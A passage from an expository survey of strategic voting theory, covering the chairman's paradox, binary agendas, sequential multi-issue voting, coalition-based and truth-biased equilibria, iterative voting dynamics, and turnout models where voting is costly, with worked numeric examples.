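The chair could also do better by making a binding promise to vote for b. Member 2 would then vote for b too, and the chair would get their second choice. But an announcement alone is not credible when everyone knows that voting for a is never worse for the chair than voting for another option.

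In *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, Alós-Ferrer (2022) asks whether the result depends on repeated elimination, which he regards as controversial. He finds that two pure equilibria are trembling-hand perfect, whatever utilities the members attach to their rankings. One is the paradoxical equilibrium, and the other elects a, the chair's favourite.

In the equilibrium that elects a, the chair and member 3 vote for a, and member 2 votes for b. Member 3 would like to elect c, but switching to c would produce a three-way split, which the chair would win. Member 3 should still switch if there is a reasonable chance that member 2 will vote for c by mistake. This equilibrium holds only if member 2 is much more likely to vote by mistake for a, their last choice, than for c. Proper equilibrium rules this out because it assumes that mistakes are much less likely when they are worse for the voter who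 makes them. As Alós-Ferrer shows, only the paradoxical outcome then remains.

The chair's disadvantage extends beyond this cycle. *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited* (2007) considers all combinations of strict rankings of three candidates and reports that, with strategic voting, the chair is less likely to get what they want than either ordinary member. But if members can also be indifferent between candidates, the chair is more likely to get their way than the others.

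### Voting in stages

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out dominance-solvability, since voters may need to work out what the others will do before they know their own best ballot. *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes* (Moulin, 1979) shows that many familiar procedures are dominance-solvable. One of them, voting by elimination, also treats all voters alike and never elects a candidate if there is another whom everyone prefers.

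Another of Moulin's examples is voting by a series of two-way choices, as in many parliaments. This is a kind of stage-by-stage voting, and the schedule of choices is called a binary agenda. Miller (1988), in *Voting*, describes two common versions. In the amendment procedure, which is the pairwise voting described earlier, each winner faces the next candidate. In the successive procedure, voters decide on one candidate at a time, and the first to win a majority is elected. If they reject all but the last candidate, that candidate wins by default.

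Farquharson stated that sophisticated voting has a definite solution under any binary agenda if no voter is indifferent between candidates. His method of finding this solution is laborious because it eliminates plans for the whole series of votes. Under the amendment procedure with three candidates, each plan specifies a choice for the first vote and for each of the two possible second votes, so a voter has 2³ = 8 plans. With four candidates, each plan specifies seven choices, so a voter has 2⁷ = 128 plans.

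*A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures* (McKelvey and Niemi, 1978) provided an easier method, which starts at the last vote and works backwards. Only two candidates remain in the last vote, so everyone votes for the one they prefer. Voters can therefore predict who will win each possible last vote. This makes the vote before it effectively a choice between two predicted winners, and again everyone votes for the one they prefer. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote, back to the first.

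Suppose the committee has the same cycle of preferences, but the chair has no special power. The first vote is between a and b, and the winner faces c. Since c would beat a, the first vote is in effect a choice between c and b. A majority prefers b to c, so b wins, as in the earlier example.

The other agendas work the same way:

| First vote | Who joins for the second vote | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all vote strategically |
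|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | c | c | b |
| b against c | a | a | c |
| a against c | b | b | a |

Whoever sets the agenda can thus get any of the three candidates elected, but has to know whether the voters will be sincere or strategic. If they are sincere, the agenda-setter does best to put their favourite last, so that it faces only one opponent. With strategic voters, the candidate placed last on the agenda always loses in this example. Miller notes that, more generally, a late place helps a candidate under sincere voting and hurts under sophisticated voting.

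If there is a Condorcet winner, strategic voters elect that candidate under every binary agenda. This follows by working backward from the last vote, where a majority votes for the Condorcet winner if that candidate is still available. At the vote before that, at least one of the two choices keeps the Condorcet winner available and so leads to that candidate's victory. A majority prefers this to whatever else the vote could lead to. The same argument applies at every earlier vote, so the Condorcet winner is never eliminated.

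Sincere voting does not guarantee this under the successive procedure, as another of Miller's examples shows. Two voters rank a over b over c, one ranks b over a over c, and two rank c over b over a. The Condorcet winner is b. Suppose that b comes up first and that voters approve a candidate only if it is their favourite among those remaining. Then b gets only one vote out of five, and a then beats c. Strategic voters foresee that rejecting b will elect a, so the three who prefer b to a approve b at once.

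Binary agendas are therefore more predictable than a single plurality vote. In the 21-voter election, strategic voters would elect c under any binary agenda, while repeatedly eliminating dominated ballots under plurality does not determine a winner. When there is no Condorcet winner, though, the choice of agenda can determine the result.

*The Theory of Voting and Equilibria in Noncooperative Games* (Sloth, 1993) offers another justification for these predictions. It finds that with two candidates, voting one at a time, as in a roll call, has the same outcomes as sophisticated voting by secret ballot. For the roll call, it is enough to assume that every voter makes a best choice when their turn comes, without repeated elimination. A similar result holds for the stationary equilibria of a series of roll calls with a fixed agenda. These equilibria limit how much voters' choices can depend on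 the details of past votes.

### Voting issue by issue

Groups often vote on several issues in turn, and then each possible combination of decisions is a candidate. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, give an example with three residents who must decide whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court:

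| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | tennis only | pool only | neither |
| 2 | pool only | both | tennis only | neither |
| 3 | tennis only | neither | pool only | both |

The residents vote on the pool first. If it passes, residents 2 and 3 will vote against the tennis court, and the group will build only the pool. If the pool fails, everyone will vote for the tennis court. The first vote is therefore a choice between only the pool and only the tennis court, and residents 1 and 3 prefer only the tennis court. Resident 1 votes against the pool despite wanting one whether or not there is a tennis court, and the group builds only the tennis court.

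If the residents vote on the tennis court first, they build only the pool. Residents 1 and 2 would add a pool whether or not the court passes, so the first vote is between "both" and "pool only", and residents 2 and 3 prefer "pool only". The order matters because the majority preferences form a cycle. A majority prefers "tennis only" to "pool only", "pool only" to "both", and "both" to "tennis only".

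With more issues, the result can be much worse. Xia and colleagues prove that with p yes-or-no issues and at least 2p² + 1 voters, strategic voting can elect a combination that every voter ranks among their bottom p/2 + 2, rounded down. In the same example, there are 2ᵖ − p(p + 1)/2 other combinations that every voter prefers to the winner.

Ten issues, for example, make 1,024 combinations. With 201 voters, the winner can be among the seven worst for every voter, and there can be 969 other combinations that they all prefer to it. This is possible because working backwards only requires the winner to beat ten other combinations by a majority, one for each issue, and never compares it with the rest.

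Changing the order of the issues may not help. Xia and colleagues construct preferences over p issues for which the same combination wins in every order, and every voter ranks it among their bottom p + 2. With ten issues, that is the bottom 12 of 1,024 combinations. The construction needs at least 2ᵖ⁺¹ voters, or 2,048 for ten issues.

These are worst cases, and the theorems do not show how often they occur. Some restrictions on preferences also make them milder. If each voter's preference on every issue is independent of the outcomes of the others, strategic and sincere voting give the same result, and the order of the issues makes no difference. The winner can still be unpopular, but with ten issues, at least one voter must rank it 32nd from the bottom or higher.

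The guarantee is stronger if all voters care more about each issue than about all the later ones combined. With at least two issues and five voters, strategic and sincere voting again agree, at least one voter ranks the winner in the top quarter of all combinations, and at least half rank it in the top half.

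## Do coalitions, a taste for honesty or gradual adjustment pick out better equilibria?

Most of the equilibrium concepts discussed so far require only that no voter can gain by switching alone, so a candidate whom nobody wants can win in equilibrium. Theorists have tried to avoid such outcomes by letting voters switch in groups, by assuming that voters slightly prefer to vote honestly, and by following voters as they adjust their ballots, starting from sincere votes.

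### Switching in groups

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed the strong equilibrium, a profile from which no group of voters can switch together and make every member better off. A single voter counts as a group, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. It rules out the earlier case in which all voters rank a first but b and c tie, because everyone would gain by switching to a together.

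Suppose that the number of voters is odd and a fixed order breaks ties. Then the winners of strong equilibria under plurality are exactly the Condorcet winners. The proof is short:

- Suppose x wins but is not the Condorcet winner. Then a majority prefers some candidate y to x. If they all vote for y, y has more than half the votes and wins, so the original profile was not a strong equilibrium.
- Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and everyone votes for x. A group that switches to elect y must consist entirely of voters who prefer y to x, and fewer than half of the voters do. The rest still vote for x, so x still wins.

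The argument relies only on a majority's power to elect whichever candidate it likes, so it extends beyond plurality. *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners* (Sertel and Sanver, 2004) proves the result for a class of rules that includes plurality with a runoff.

In the 21-voter election, c is the only candidate who can win in a strong equilibrium. If the majority preferences form a cycle, there is no strong equilibrium, because some majority can always replace the winner.

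Breaking ties by lot can also eliminate strong equilibria. Suppose four voters rank a over c over b, four rank b over c over a, and one ranks c first. Then c is the Condorcet winner, beating each opponent by five votes to four. But if the first eight voters like their second choice only slightly more than their last, they can split their votes equally between a and b. Each of them then has an even chance of getting their favourite, which they prefer to a certain win for c.

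### Coalitions that can't trust their members

Strong equilibrium also excludes a set of votes when a coalition could gain by changing its votes together, even if some members would then break the agreement. In the 21-voter election, suppose everyone votes for whichever of a and b they prefer, so b wins by 13 to 8. Thirteen voters prefer c to b, and they could elect c together. But seven of them rank a first, and the other six rank a last. Once the six have switched from b to c, the seven can go back to a, who then wins with 8 votes to 7 for b and 6 for c. The six would therefore be unwise to join the agreement.

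In 1987, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston addressed this problem by defining a coalition-proof equilibrium as a profile in which no group has a profitable joint switch that is itself safe from further switches by some of its members.

*Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule* (Messner and Polborn, 2005) combines a version of this idea with trembles, a small chance that each ballot goes uncounted. All voters with the same ranking follow a leader who shares it, and the leaders can make non-binding deals. A deal threatens an equilibrium only if no subgroup of the leaders involved would gain by breaking it.

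When few ballots go missing, a vote is much more likely to decide between the top two candidates than to help anyone further behind. Messner and Polborn prove that exactly two candidates receive votes in equilibrium, and that everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer. They assume that every possible ranking of the candidates is held by at least one voter, that one candidate has more first-choice supporters than any other, and that no two candidates would tie head to head.

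With three candidates, this leaves three possible contests, and the possibility of deals eliminates some of them. Here is an example with 25 voters whose majority preferences form a cycle:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | a, b, c |
| 7 | b, c, a |
| 6 | c, a, b |
| 1 | a, c, b |
| 1 | b, a, c |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Candidate a has ten first-choice supporters, b has eight and c has seven. In two-way votes, a beats b by 16 to 9, b beats c by 17 to 8, and c beats a by 14 to 11.

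- **If the contest is between b and c,** b would win. But the ten voters who rank a first can all vote for a, who then beats b by 10 to 8. They have no reason to break this deal, since it gets them their favourite.
- **If the contest is between a and b,** a would win. But the 14 voters who prefer c to a can elect c. Half of them rank b first, but if they went back to b, a would win, which is their worst result. So this deal also holds.
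- **If the contest is between a and c,** c wins. The 17 voters who prefer b to c could elect b, but nine of them rank a first. Once the others had switched to b, those nine could elect a by returning to a. The others can foresee this, so the deal fails.

Only the victory for c survives. Messner and Polborn show that in every three-candidate cycle that meets their assumptions, the winner is the candidate who beats the one with the most first-choice supporters. Having the most supporters is a disadvantage here because it makes those supporters untrustworthy coalition partners.

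The concept also guarantees victory to a candidate with what Messner and Polborn call a strategic majority. A candidate has one if, for every rival, more voters rank the candidate first than prefer that rival to the candidate. Such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner, but may be the first choice of fewer than half the voters.

Other Condorcet winners are less secure. In the 21-voter election, the contest between a and b survives, for the reason given above, and so does the contest between a and c. So either b or c can win, whereas strong equilibrium selects only c.

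Sometimes nothing survives, even with a Condorcet winner. Messner and Polborn give this example with 100 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 17 | a, b, c |
| 18 | a, c, b |
| 17 | b, a, c |
| 17 | b, c, a |
| 25 | c, a, b |
| 6 | c, b, a |

Candidate a beats b by 60 to 40 and c by 52 to 48, but to beat b it needs the 25 voters who rank c first and a second. If everyone who prefers c to a votes for c instead, c wins with 48 votes to 35 for a. In a contest between a and c, the 40 voters who prefer b to a can elect b by all voting for b. In a contest between b and c, a's 35 first-choice supporters can elect a. The voters in each group would keep to their agreement, so no equilibrium remains.

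If no ballots could be lost, a unanimous vote for candidate a would be a strong equilibrium in this election. It fails here because any group that prefers another candidate would rather vote for that candidate, in case enough of the votes for a go missing.

### A slight preference for honesty

A truth-biased voter votes sincerely unless another ballot would improve the result. Researchers usually model this by adding a bonus to the voter's payoff for a sincere ballot, too small to outweigh any change in the result.

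This is enough to prevent voters from electing a candidate z whom they all rank last. If a voter for z is not pivotal, they do better by voting for their favourite and getting the bonus. If they are pivotal, they get a better result by abandoning z. So nobody votes for z in equilibrium.

*Equilibria of Plurality Voting* shows that in equilibrium, every truth-biased voter votes either for their favourite or for a winner. Each insincere vote for the winner must also affect the outcome, or the voter would switch back to their favourite. Obraztsova, Markakis and Thompson (2013) prove in *Plurality voting with truth-biased agents* that, with a fixed tie-breaking order, every equilibrium with insincere votes has a rival who would win with one more vote and who gets the vote of everyone who ranks them first.

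We can use these facts to find every equilibrium of the 21-voter election when ties are broken alphabetically:

| Votes for a, b and c | Winner | Who votes insincerely | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6 | a | Nobody | 1 |
| 8, 9, 4 | b | Two of c's six supporters | 15 |
| 8, 4, 9 | c | Three of b's seven supporters | 35 |

Truth bias leaves 51 equilibria out of more than ten billion profiles, but all three candidates can still win, including a, the Condorcet loser. In this respect truth bias can do worse than strong equilibrium and Messner and Polborn's concept, which both exclude a.

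The insincere equilibria also depend on exact coordination. If every group were ten times larger, a would have 80 sincere votes, b 70 and c 60. For b to win in equilibrium, exactly 11 of c's supporters would have to vote for b, and nothing in the model determines which 11. Sincere voting needs no such coordination, and it is an equilibrium for truth-biased voters whenever the sincere winner leads by at least two votes, as it nearly always does in a large electorate.

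In small electorates there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose that six voters have these rankings and that ties are broken alphabetically:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, a, c, d |
| 1 | c, b, a, d |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |

If everyone votes sincerely, a and b tie and a wins. The supporter of c can then elect b by switching to b. In response, the supporter of d switches to a, which restores the tie and elects a. Voting for b now achieves nothing for c's supporter, who returns to c. Now a would win even without the vote of d's supporter, who returns to d, so everyone is voting sincerely again. No other profile is an equilibrium either.

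Determining which elections have an equilibrium is also hard. Obraztsova, Markakis and Thompson show that deciding whether a given candidate can win with a given score is computationally hard. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* shows that deciding whether any pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, whether ties are broken by a fixed order or by either of two random methods.

### How good are the honest equilibria?

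Thompson, Lev and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria*, measured the effect of truth bias by computing all the pure equilibria of 1,000 elections. Each had ten voters with random rankings of five candidates, and a random draw broke ties. Voters got 5 points if their first choice won, 4 if their second did, and so on, plus a millionth of a point for voting sincerely.

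| Assumption | Pure equilibria per election |
|---|---|
| None | More than 1,000,000 |
| No weakly dominated ballots | More than 100,000 |
| Truth-biased voters | At most 30, with a median of 3 |

With truth-biased voters, only 1.1% of the elections had no pure equilibrium, but in further tests such elections became much more common when the number of voters was odd.

Sincere voting was an equilibrium in 63% of the elections, and 80% had at least one equilibrium that elected the sincere winner. On average, 42% of equilibria elected the sincere winner with truth bias, compared with 22% without it, which is close to the 20% expected if the five candidates won equally often.

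A Condorcet winner existed in 55% of the elections, and sincere voting elected that candidate in 49% of all elections. With truth-biased voters, at least one equilibrium elected the Condorcet winner in 51%, slightly more often than sincere voting did, but every equilibrium did so in only 36%. In 93% of the elections, no equilibrium elected the candidate with the lowest total payoff.

These results assume that voters know each other's rankings. Thompson and colleagues also studied 50 elections in which voters knew only how likely each ranking was. Truth bias then made little difference. In 76% of these elections, it removed exactly five equilibria, one for each candidate, in which everyone voted for that candidate. Most elections still had an equilibrium for each of the ten pairs of candidates, in which everyone voted for whichever of the two they preferred. When voters are unsure of each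 other's preferences, an insincere vote has some chance of deciding the election, and even a small chance can outweigh the bonus for honesty.

### Adjusting one ballot at a time

Another approach is to ask which equilibrium voters would reach by themselves. *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) considers voters who can see the current count and change their ballots one at a time, as in an online poll to choose a meeting date. At each step, one voter makes a best reply, switching to the candidate they like most among those their vote would make a winner. The process stops when no voter can get a result they prefer by changing their ballot.

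Suppose the 21 voters start with sincere ballots and ties are broken by lot:

| Step | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots | 8 | 7 | 6 | a wins |
| A supporter of c switches to b | 8 | 8 | 5 | a and b tie |
| Another supporter of c switches to b | 8 | 9 | 4 | b wins |

Now nobody can improve the result alone, so the process stops. The Condorcet winner, c, could not win because it started two votes behind a, and one vote could not close the gap. If ties are broken alphabetically, nobody moves at all, and a wins.

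Meir and colleagues prove that this process always reaches an equilibrium from sincere ballots, whether ties are broken by a fixed order or at random. When ties are broken at random, each switch takes a voter to a candidate they like less than the one they leave. With m candidates, a voter can switch at most m − 1 times, so the process ends. With a fixed order, it ends from any starting point.

The theorem has several conditions, and the process can go on forever without them:

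- **Voters must move one at a time.** Suppose c has two fixed votes, one voter ranks a over b over c, and another ranks b over a over c. If they start sincerely, each can help to defeat c by joining the other. If they both switch at once, they merely trade places, and they can repeat this forever.
- **Voters must make best replies.** A voter might elect a by moving a vote from a's main rival to some third candidate, instead of voting for a. Such indirect moves can produce cycles.
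- **All votes must have equal weight.** With weighted votes and random ties, an election with only two strategic voters may have no pure equilibrium to reach.

Truth bias does not help here. Meir and colleagues report that two truth-biased voters who start sincerely and make best replies may never settle.

Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, show that if ties are broken in a fixed order, voting converges as long as voters switch only to candidates who then win. If ties are broken randomly, some orders of moves can produce cycles, but from any starting point at least one sequence of improvements ends in an equilibrium. Reyhani and Wilson, in *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules*, find that a similar process converges when each voter votes against one candidate, but can cycle under the Borda rule.

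Gradual adjustment avoids absurd winners, but mostly because it doesn't move far from sincere voting. If voters start with sincere ballots, the only possible winners are the sincere winner and candidates who are tied with it or one vote behind. In a large election, the leader is usually further ahead than that, so nobody has a reason to change their vote.

### Voters who don't trust the exact count

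Real voters often abandon a candidate who is far behind, even when their vote would not change the current result. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, explain this by assuming that voters treat a poll or count as approximate.

In the simplest version, a voter considers every result that could arise by adding or removing up to r votes in total, without assigning probabilities to them. One ballot locally dominates another if it is better for the voter in at least one of these results and worse in none. If other ballots locally dominate the voter's current one, the voter switches to whichever of them is for the candidate they like most.

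Suppose a poll of 100 voters gives 45 votes to a, 40 to b and 15 to c. One of c's supporters, who prefers b to a, thinks the count could be off by ten votes. Then b might catch up with a, but c has no chance. Voting for b is sometimes better than voting for c and never worse, so the voter switches. A voter who chose a best reply to the exact count would have no reason to switch, because one vote would not change the winner.

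The parameter r can range from 0, which makes voters treat the count as exact, to n, the number of voters, which makes them ignore it. Its effect on the 21-voter election is not simply to increase strategic voting. If ties are broken alphabetically and voters start sincerely, the results are:

| r | Final votes for a, b and c | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 7, 6 | a |
| 1 | 8, 10, 3 | b |
| 2 | 8, 11, 2 | b |
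| 3 or more | 8, 7, 6 | a |

With r at 1 or 2, c's supporters think b could beat a but c could not, so they move to b one at a time until b's lead looks safe. With r at 3 or more, they think c could still win, so they keep voting for c, and a, the Condorcet loser, wins. c does not win at any value of r.

Meir and colleagues (2014) prove that if all voters have the same r, start sincerely and move one at a time, they reach an equilibrium in at most n(m − 1) steps. Without the sincere start, some absurd equilibria remain. For example, if everyone votes for their common last choice and r is small, voters see only one possible winner and have no reason to move. Truth bias solves this, because voters who see no chance of affecting the result go back to their favourites. The process still converges from sincere ballots if voters need less reason to keep a strategic vote than to adopt one.

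The paper also tests the model in simulations with 108 ways of generating preferences. As in the 21-voter example, strategic voting rose and then fell as r increased. Near the peak, more than 75% of voters ended up voting for two candidates. The Condorcet winner also won more often than under sincere voting, and the average voter was better off.

The starting ballots had a limited effect on the winner. When r was near its peak and preferences were uniformly random, 75–85% of an electorate's runs from random ballots elected the same winner. Simulations in which r varied between voters also converged every time, although the theorem does not cover them.

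### What if everyone reacts to the same poll?

Before a large election, many voters see a new poll at about the same time. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) study voters who all revise their ballots at once after each poll. Each voter allows for rare, equally likely mistakes by the others, as in the stricter version of trembling-hand perfection described earlier.

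If voters start by voting sincerely and the top two candidates are each at least four votes ahead of all the other candidates, then after a single revision everyone votes for whichever of the top two they prefer, and nobody wants to change their vote again. With three candidates, the runner-up only needs to be two votes ahead of the third. If the preferences of N voters are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that one revision is not enough shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

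This stability does not guarantee a good winner. If each group in the 21-voter election were ten times larger, a would get 80 votes in the first poll, b 70 and c 60. All of c's supporters would then move to b, who would win by 130 to 80. The Condorcet loser, a, would be defeated, as it would in any two-way contest, but the Condorcet winner, c, would be eliminated because it came third in the first poll.

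When the candidates are closer together, voters can overreact. Weigel and colleagues give an example with nine voters, in which a starts with four votes, b with three and c with two. The supporters of c move to b, while b's supporters, who like a almost as much, see c close behind and move to a. In the next poll, a has seven votes and b has two. With c out of the race, b's original supporters return, and b wins five to four.

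In other close elections, the polls never settle. In an example with six voters, two support each candidate at first. The supporters of a and b all rank c second and like c almost as much as their favourites, so they move to c. At the same time, one of c's supporters moves to a and the other to b, which gives c four votes and the others one each. c's two original supporters then return, giving c all six votes. The supporters of a and b then go back to their favourites, and the cycle starts again. In another six-voter example, a and b take turns in the lead.

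Larger electorates can have longer cycles, even with only three candidates. For every odd number L from 3 up, Weigel and colleagues construct an election with 3(L + 4) voters in which the polls repeat every L rounds. With 27 voters, for example, the polls go through five different results before repeating. The individual ballots take ten rounds to repeat, because when the first poll result returns, some voters have swapped roles.

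## What happens when voting costs something and voters may stay home?

In most of the models so far, voting is free, but even a tiny cost removes many equilibria. If everyone votes for z, for example, z would still win with one vote fewer, so each voter would rather stay home. A cost also gives voters a reason to leave the voting to others who share their views, and this can leave an election with no pure equilibrium.

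### Lazy voters with known preferences

A lazy voter abstains unless voting would improve the result. Desmedt and Elkind assume that voting costs less than any difference a voter sees between two results, so even a slight improvement justifies voting. Voters know each other's utilities, no voter is indifferent between two different results, and a lottery breaks ties. If nobody votes, the election is invalid, which everyone considers worse than any winner.

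Suppose x is the sole winner in a pure equilibrium. Nobody votes for a losing candidate, since that vote would be wasted, and x gets exactly one vote, since a second would be unnecessary. But then anyone who prefers some y to x could vote for y and force a tie. So no such voter exists, and x must be everyone's first choice. If everyone ranks x first, it is an equilibrium for one of them to vote for x and the rest to stay home.

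The other possibility is a tie between k candidates. Nobody abstains in that case, because an abstainer could break the tie. The n voters therefore divide equally, with n/k votes for each tied candidate, and two conditions must hold:

- Each voter votes for their favourite among the tied candidates. Each of these candidates must therefore be the favourite of exactly n/k voters when compared only with the others in the tie.
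- Each voter prefers the lottery to a certain win for any of the other tied candidates. Otherwise they could switch to that candidate, who would then win outright.

The second condition always holds when two candidates tie, but when three tie, whether it holds depends on how much each voter likes their second choice, as in the earlier three-way ties.

Desmedt and Elkind state that these conditions are also sufficient, but *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* gives an exception. Suppose two voters both rank x first, but one votes for y and the other for z. Both conditions can hold, yet either voter would do better by switching to x, who would then be in the tie. This exception can arise only if there are at least as many candidates as voters. In equilibrium, if each tied candidate has only one vote, every voter must be voting for their overall favourite.

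Pure equilibria are therefore rare. In a two-candidate race, there is none if a majority prefers one candidate and a minority prefers the other, because a sole winner requires unanimity and a tie requires an even split. There is none in the 21-voter election either. An odd number of voters can't produce a two-way tie, and a three-way tie would need seven first-choice supporters for each candidate instead of eight, seven and six. Desmedt and Elkind note that if preferences are uniformly random and the number of candidates is fixed, the probability that a pure equilibrium exists goes to zero as the electorate grows. (Voting one after another always has one.)

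Laziness doesn't guarantee a good winner even when a pure equilibrium exists. Desmedt and Elkind give an example with four voters:

| Voters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ballots in the bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | C |

In the good equilibrium, one person votes for A and the others stay home. In the bad one, B and C tie with two votes each, which is worth 1.5 to every voter, although A would give them all 5. Any voter who switches to A or stays home makes their last choice win, which is worth only 1 to them. This is the same kind of tie that survived trembling-hand perfection and Mertens stability earlier, and a small cost of voting does not remove it because every vote is pivotal. If there were more candidates whom everyone ranked below A but above B and C, the tie would still be an equilibrium, and the winner would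 be one of every voter's two lowest-ranked candidates.

Deciding whether an election with lazy voters has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. Checking whether a given set of candidates can tie is easy, but m candidates form 2ᵐ sets, and every known method must search a very large number of them in the worst case. Ten candidates form only about a thousand sets, so the difficulty matters only when there are many candidates.

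### How the tie-breaking rule matters

Breaking ties by a fixed order of candidates makes it easy to tell whether an equilibrium exists, but it has odd effects. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* assumes that if nobody votes, all candidates tie at zero and the first in the order wins. Under this assumption, at most one person votes in any pure equilibrium.

Suppose ties are broken alphabetically and only one voter has voted, for x. Another voter, acting alone, can change the winner only by voting for a candidate who comes before x and so wins the 1-1 tie. So x can win with one vote in equilibrium only if every voter prefers x to all earlier candidates and at least one voter ranks x first.

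Being first in the tie-breaking order is a handicap for candidate a. In equilibrium, a can win only if everyone ranks a first, while b wins if at least one voter ranks b first and nobody prefers a to b. If some voters but not all rank a first, there is no equilibrium. Suppose nobody votes, so that a wins by default. Someone who prefers b then votes for b, and a supporter of a responds by voting for a, who wins the tie. The vote for b is now useless, so b's supporter stays home. But then a would win without any votes, so a's supporter stays home too, and the process starts again.

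This instability disappears under Desmedt and Elkind's assumption that an election with no votes is invalid. Candidate a is then the only possible winner if at least one voter ranks a first. In the 21-voter election, a would win by one vote to none. The 13 voters who rank a last would all stay home, because none of them could defeat a on their own.

*Equilibria of Plurality Voting* also considers breaking ties by choosing a random voter and electing the tied candidate that voter prefers. This gives almost the same equilibria as drawing lots, except that nobody needs to vote if everyone has the same favourite.

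### Mixed equilibria

When there is no pure equilibrium, there can still be one in which voters randomise. Take two voters who support A and one who supports B. Each voter gets 1 if their candidate wins and 0 if their candidate loses. A fair lottery breaks ties, including 0-0, so a tie is worth ½. Voting costs c < ½.

No pure-strategy profile is stable. If one A-supporter votes, the B-supporter votes to force a tie. The other A-supporter then votes to break the tie, so the B-supporter stays home, and one of the A-supporters can stay home again.

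Let each A-supporter vote with probability p and the B-supporter with probability q. Since voters who randomise must be indifferent, we can work out both probabilities:

- The B-supporter gains ½ by voting unless both A-supporters vote, which happens with probability p². Indifference requires ½(1 − p²) = c, so p = √(1 − 2c).
- An A-supporter gains ½ by voting unless the other A-supporter votes and the B-supporter does not, which happens with probability p(1 − q). Indifference requires ½(1 − p(1 − q)) = c, so p(1 − q) = 1 − 2c. Since p² is also 1 − 2c, this means that 1 − q = p, and so q = 1 − √(1 − 2c).

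The results at three different costs are:

| Cost of voting | Chance that each A-supporter votes | Chance that the B-supporter votes | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 63% |

When the cost of voting is low, the majority nearly always wins, much as it would if everyone had to vote. As the cost rises, each A-supporter relies more on the other to vote. The B-supporter then has more chances to affect the result, and so votes more often despite the higher cost.

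This is the only equilibrium in which the A-supporters behave alike, but there are others. One A-supporter can vote for certain while the other votes with probability 1 − 2c and the B-supporter votes with probability 2c. Nothing in the game determines which A-supporter takes which role. At a cost of 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and A again wins 98% of the time.

### Turnout in larger electorates

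Theorists of national elections started from a simpler rule, the "calculus of voting". Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, trace it to Anthony Downs's work in 1957 and its later development by Gordon Tullock, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook. A citizen votes if

pB + D ≥ C,

where p is the probability that their vote decides the election, B is the benefit of getting the result they want, D is any benefit from the act of voting itself, and C is the cost.

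If D is zero and millions of people vote, p is so small that almost any cost exceeds pB, and a rational person facing such a cost would stay home. Everyone staying home can't be an equilibrium, though, because one voter could then decide the election alone. Since p depends on how many others vote, a theory of turnout has to determine p and turnout together.

In *A Strategic Calculus of Voting* (1983), Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal modeled voting between two groups of known size whose members all face the same known cost. They found many equilibria, and some can have high turnout even with millions of voters. If the two groups are equal, everyone can vote in equilibrium, because the result is an exact tie and so every vote is pivotal. If they are unequal, there are equilibria in which the race is close and turnout is about twice the smaller group's share of the electorate. With a 45-55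 split, for example, about 90% would vote.

These equilibria require the two sides' votes to balance very precisely, which is hard to believe if voters are unsure who else will turn out. In *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (1985), Palfrey and Rosenthal assumed that each voter knows their own cost but only the distribution of other people's. John Ledyard had analysed a similar model in 1984. Nobody needs to randomise in these models. Each voter votes if their cost is below a cutoff, and to everyone else this looks like chance, as in Harsanyi's defence of mixed strategies. The cutoff is

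½ × (value of winning) × (probability that the vote makes or breaks a tie).

The ½ is there because one vote can turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, but never a loss into a win.

Turnout is positive in these models but falls towards zero as the electorate grows, unless voting costs some people nothing or some enjoy it. Suppose a million other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side. The probability of an exact tie is about 1 in 1,250, so a vote is worth about 1/2,500 of the value of winning. If each instead votes for one particular side with probability 51%, and everyone knows this, the probability of a tie is around 10⁻⁹⁰.

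Equilibrium turnout adjusts to these odds. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that voters' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 55, as in the experiment described below. For two equal groups, a rough calculation gives a turnout of 0.81/N^(1/3), where N is the size of the electorate. This is about 22% for 51 people and 0.8% for a million. The number of votes still grows with the electorate, to about 8,000 for a million people, but far more slowly.

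### Why might so many people vote anyway?

One explanation is that voters do not know how popular each candidate is. Suppose that 50,000 other people will vote and that A's share is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%. The probability of a tie is then about 1 in 5,000. That is much higher than if everyone knew that A's share would be close to 52%, but a voter must still value victory at at least 10,000 times the cost of voting for it to be worth voting.

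That may be fairly reasonable for voters who care about other people. In the altruistic model that Merlo and Palfrey describe, a voter puts some weight on the payoffs of everyone on their side. A vote is less likely to change the result in a larger electorate, but more people benefit if it does. When the candidates' popularity is uncertain, the probability of a tie is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes, so the two effects can cancel out.

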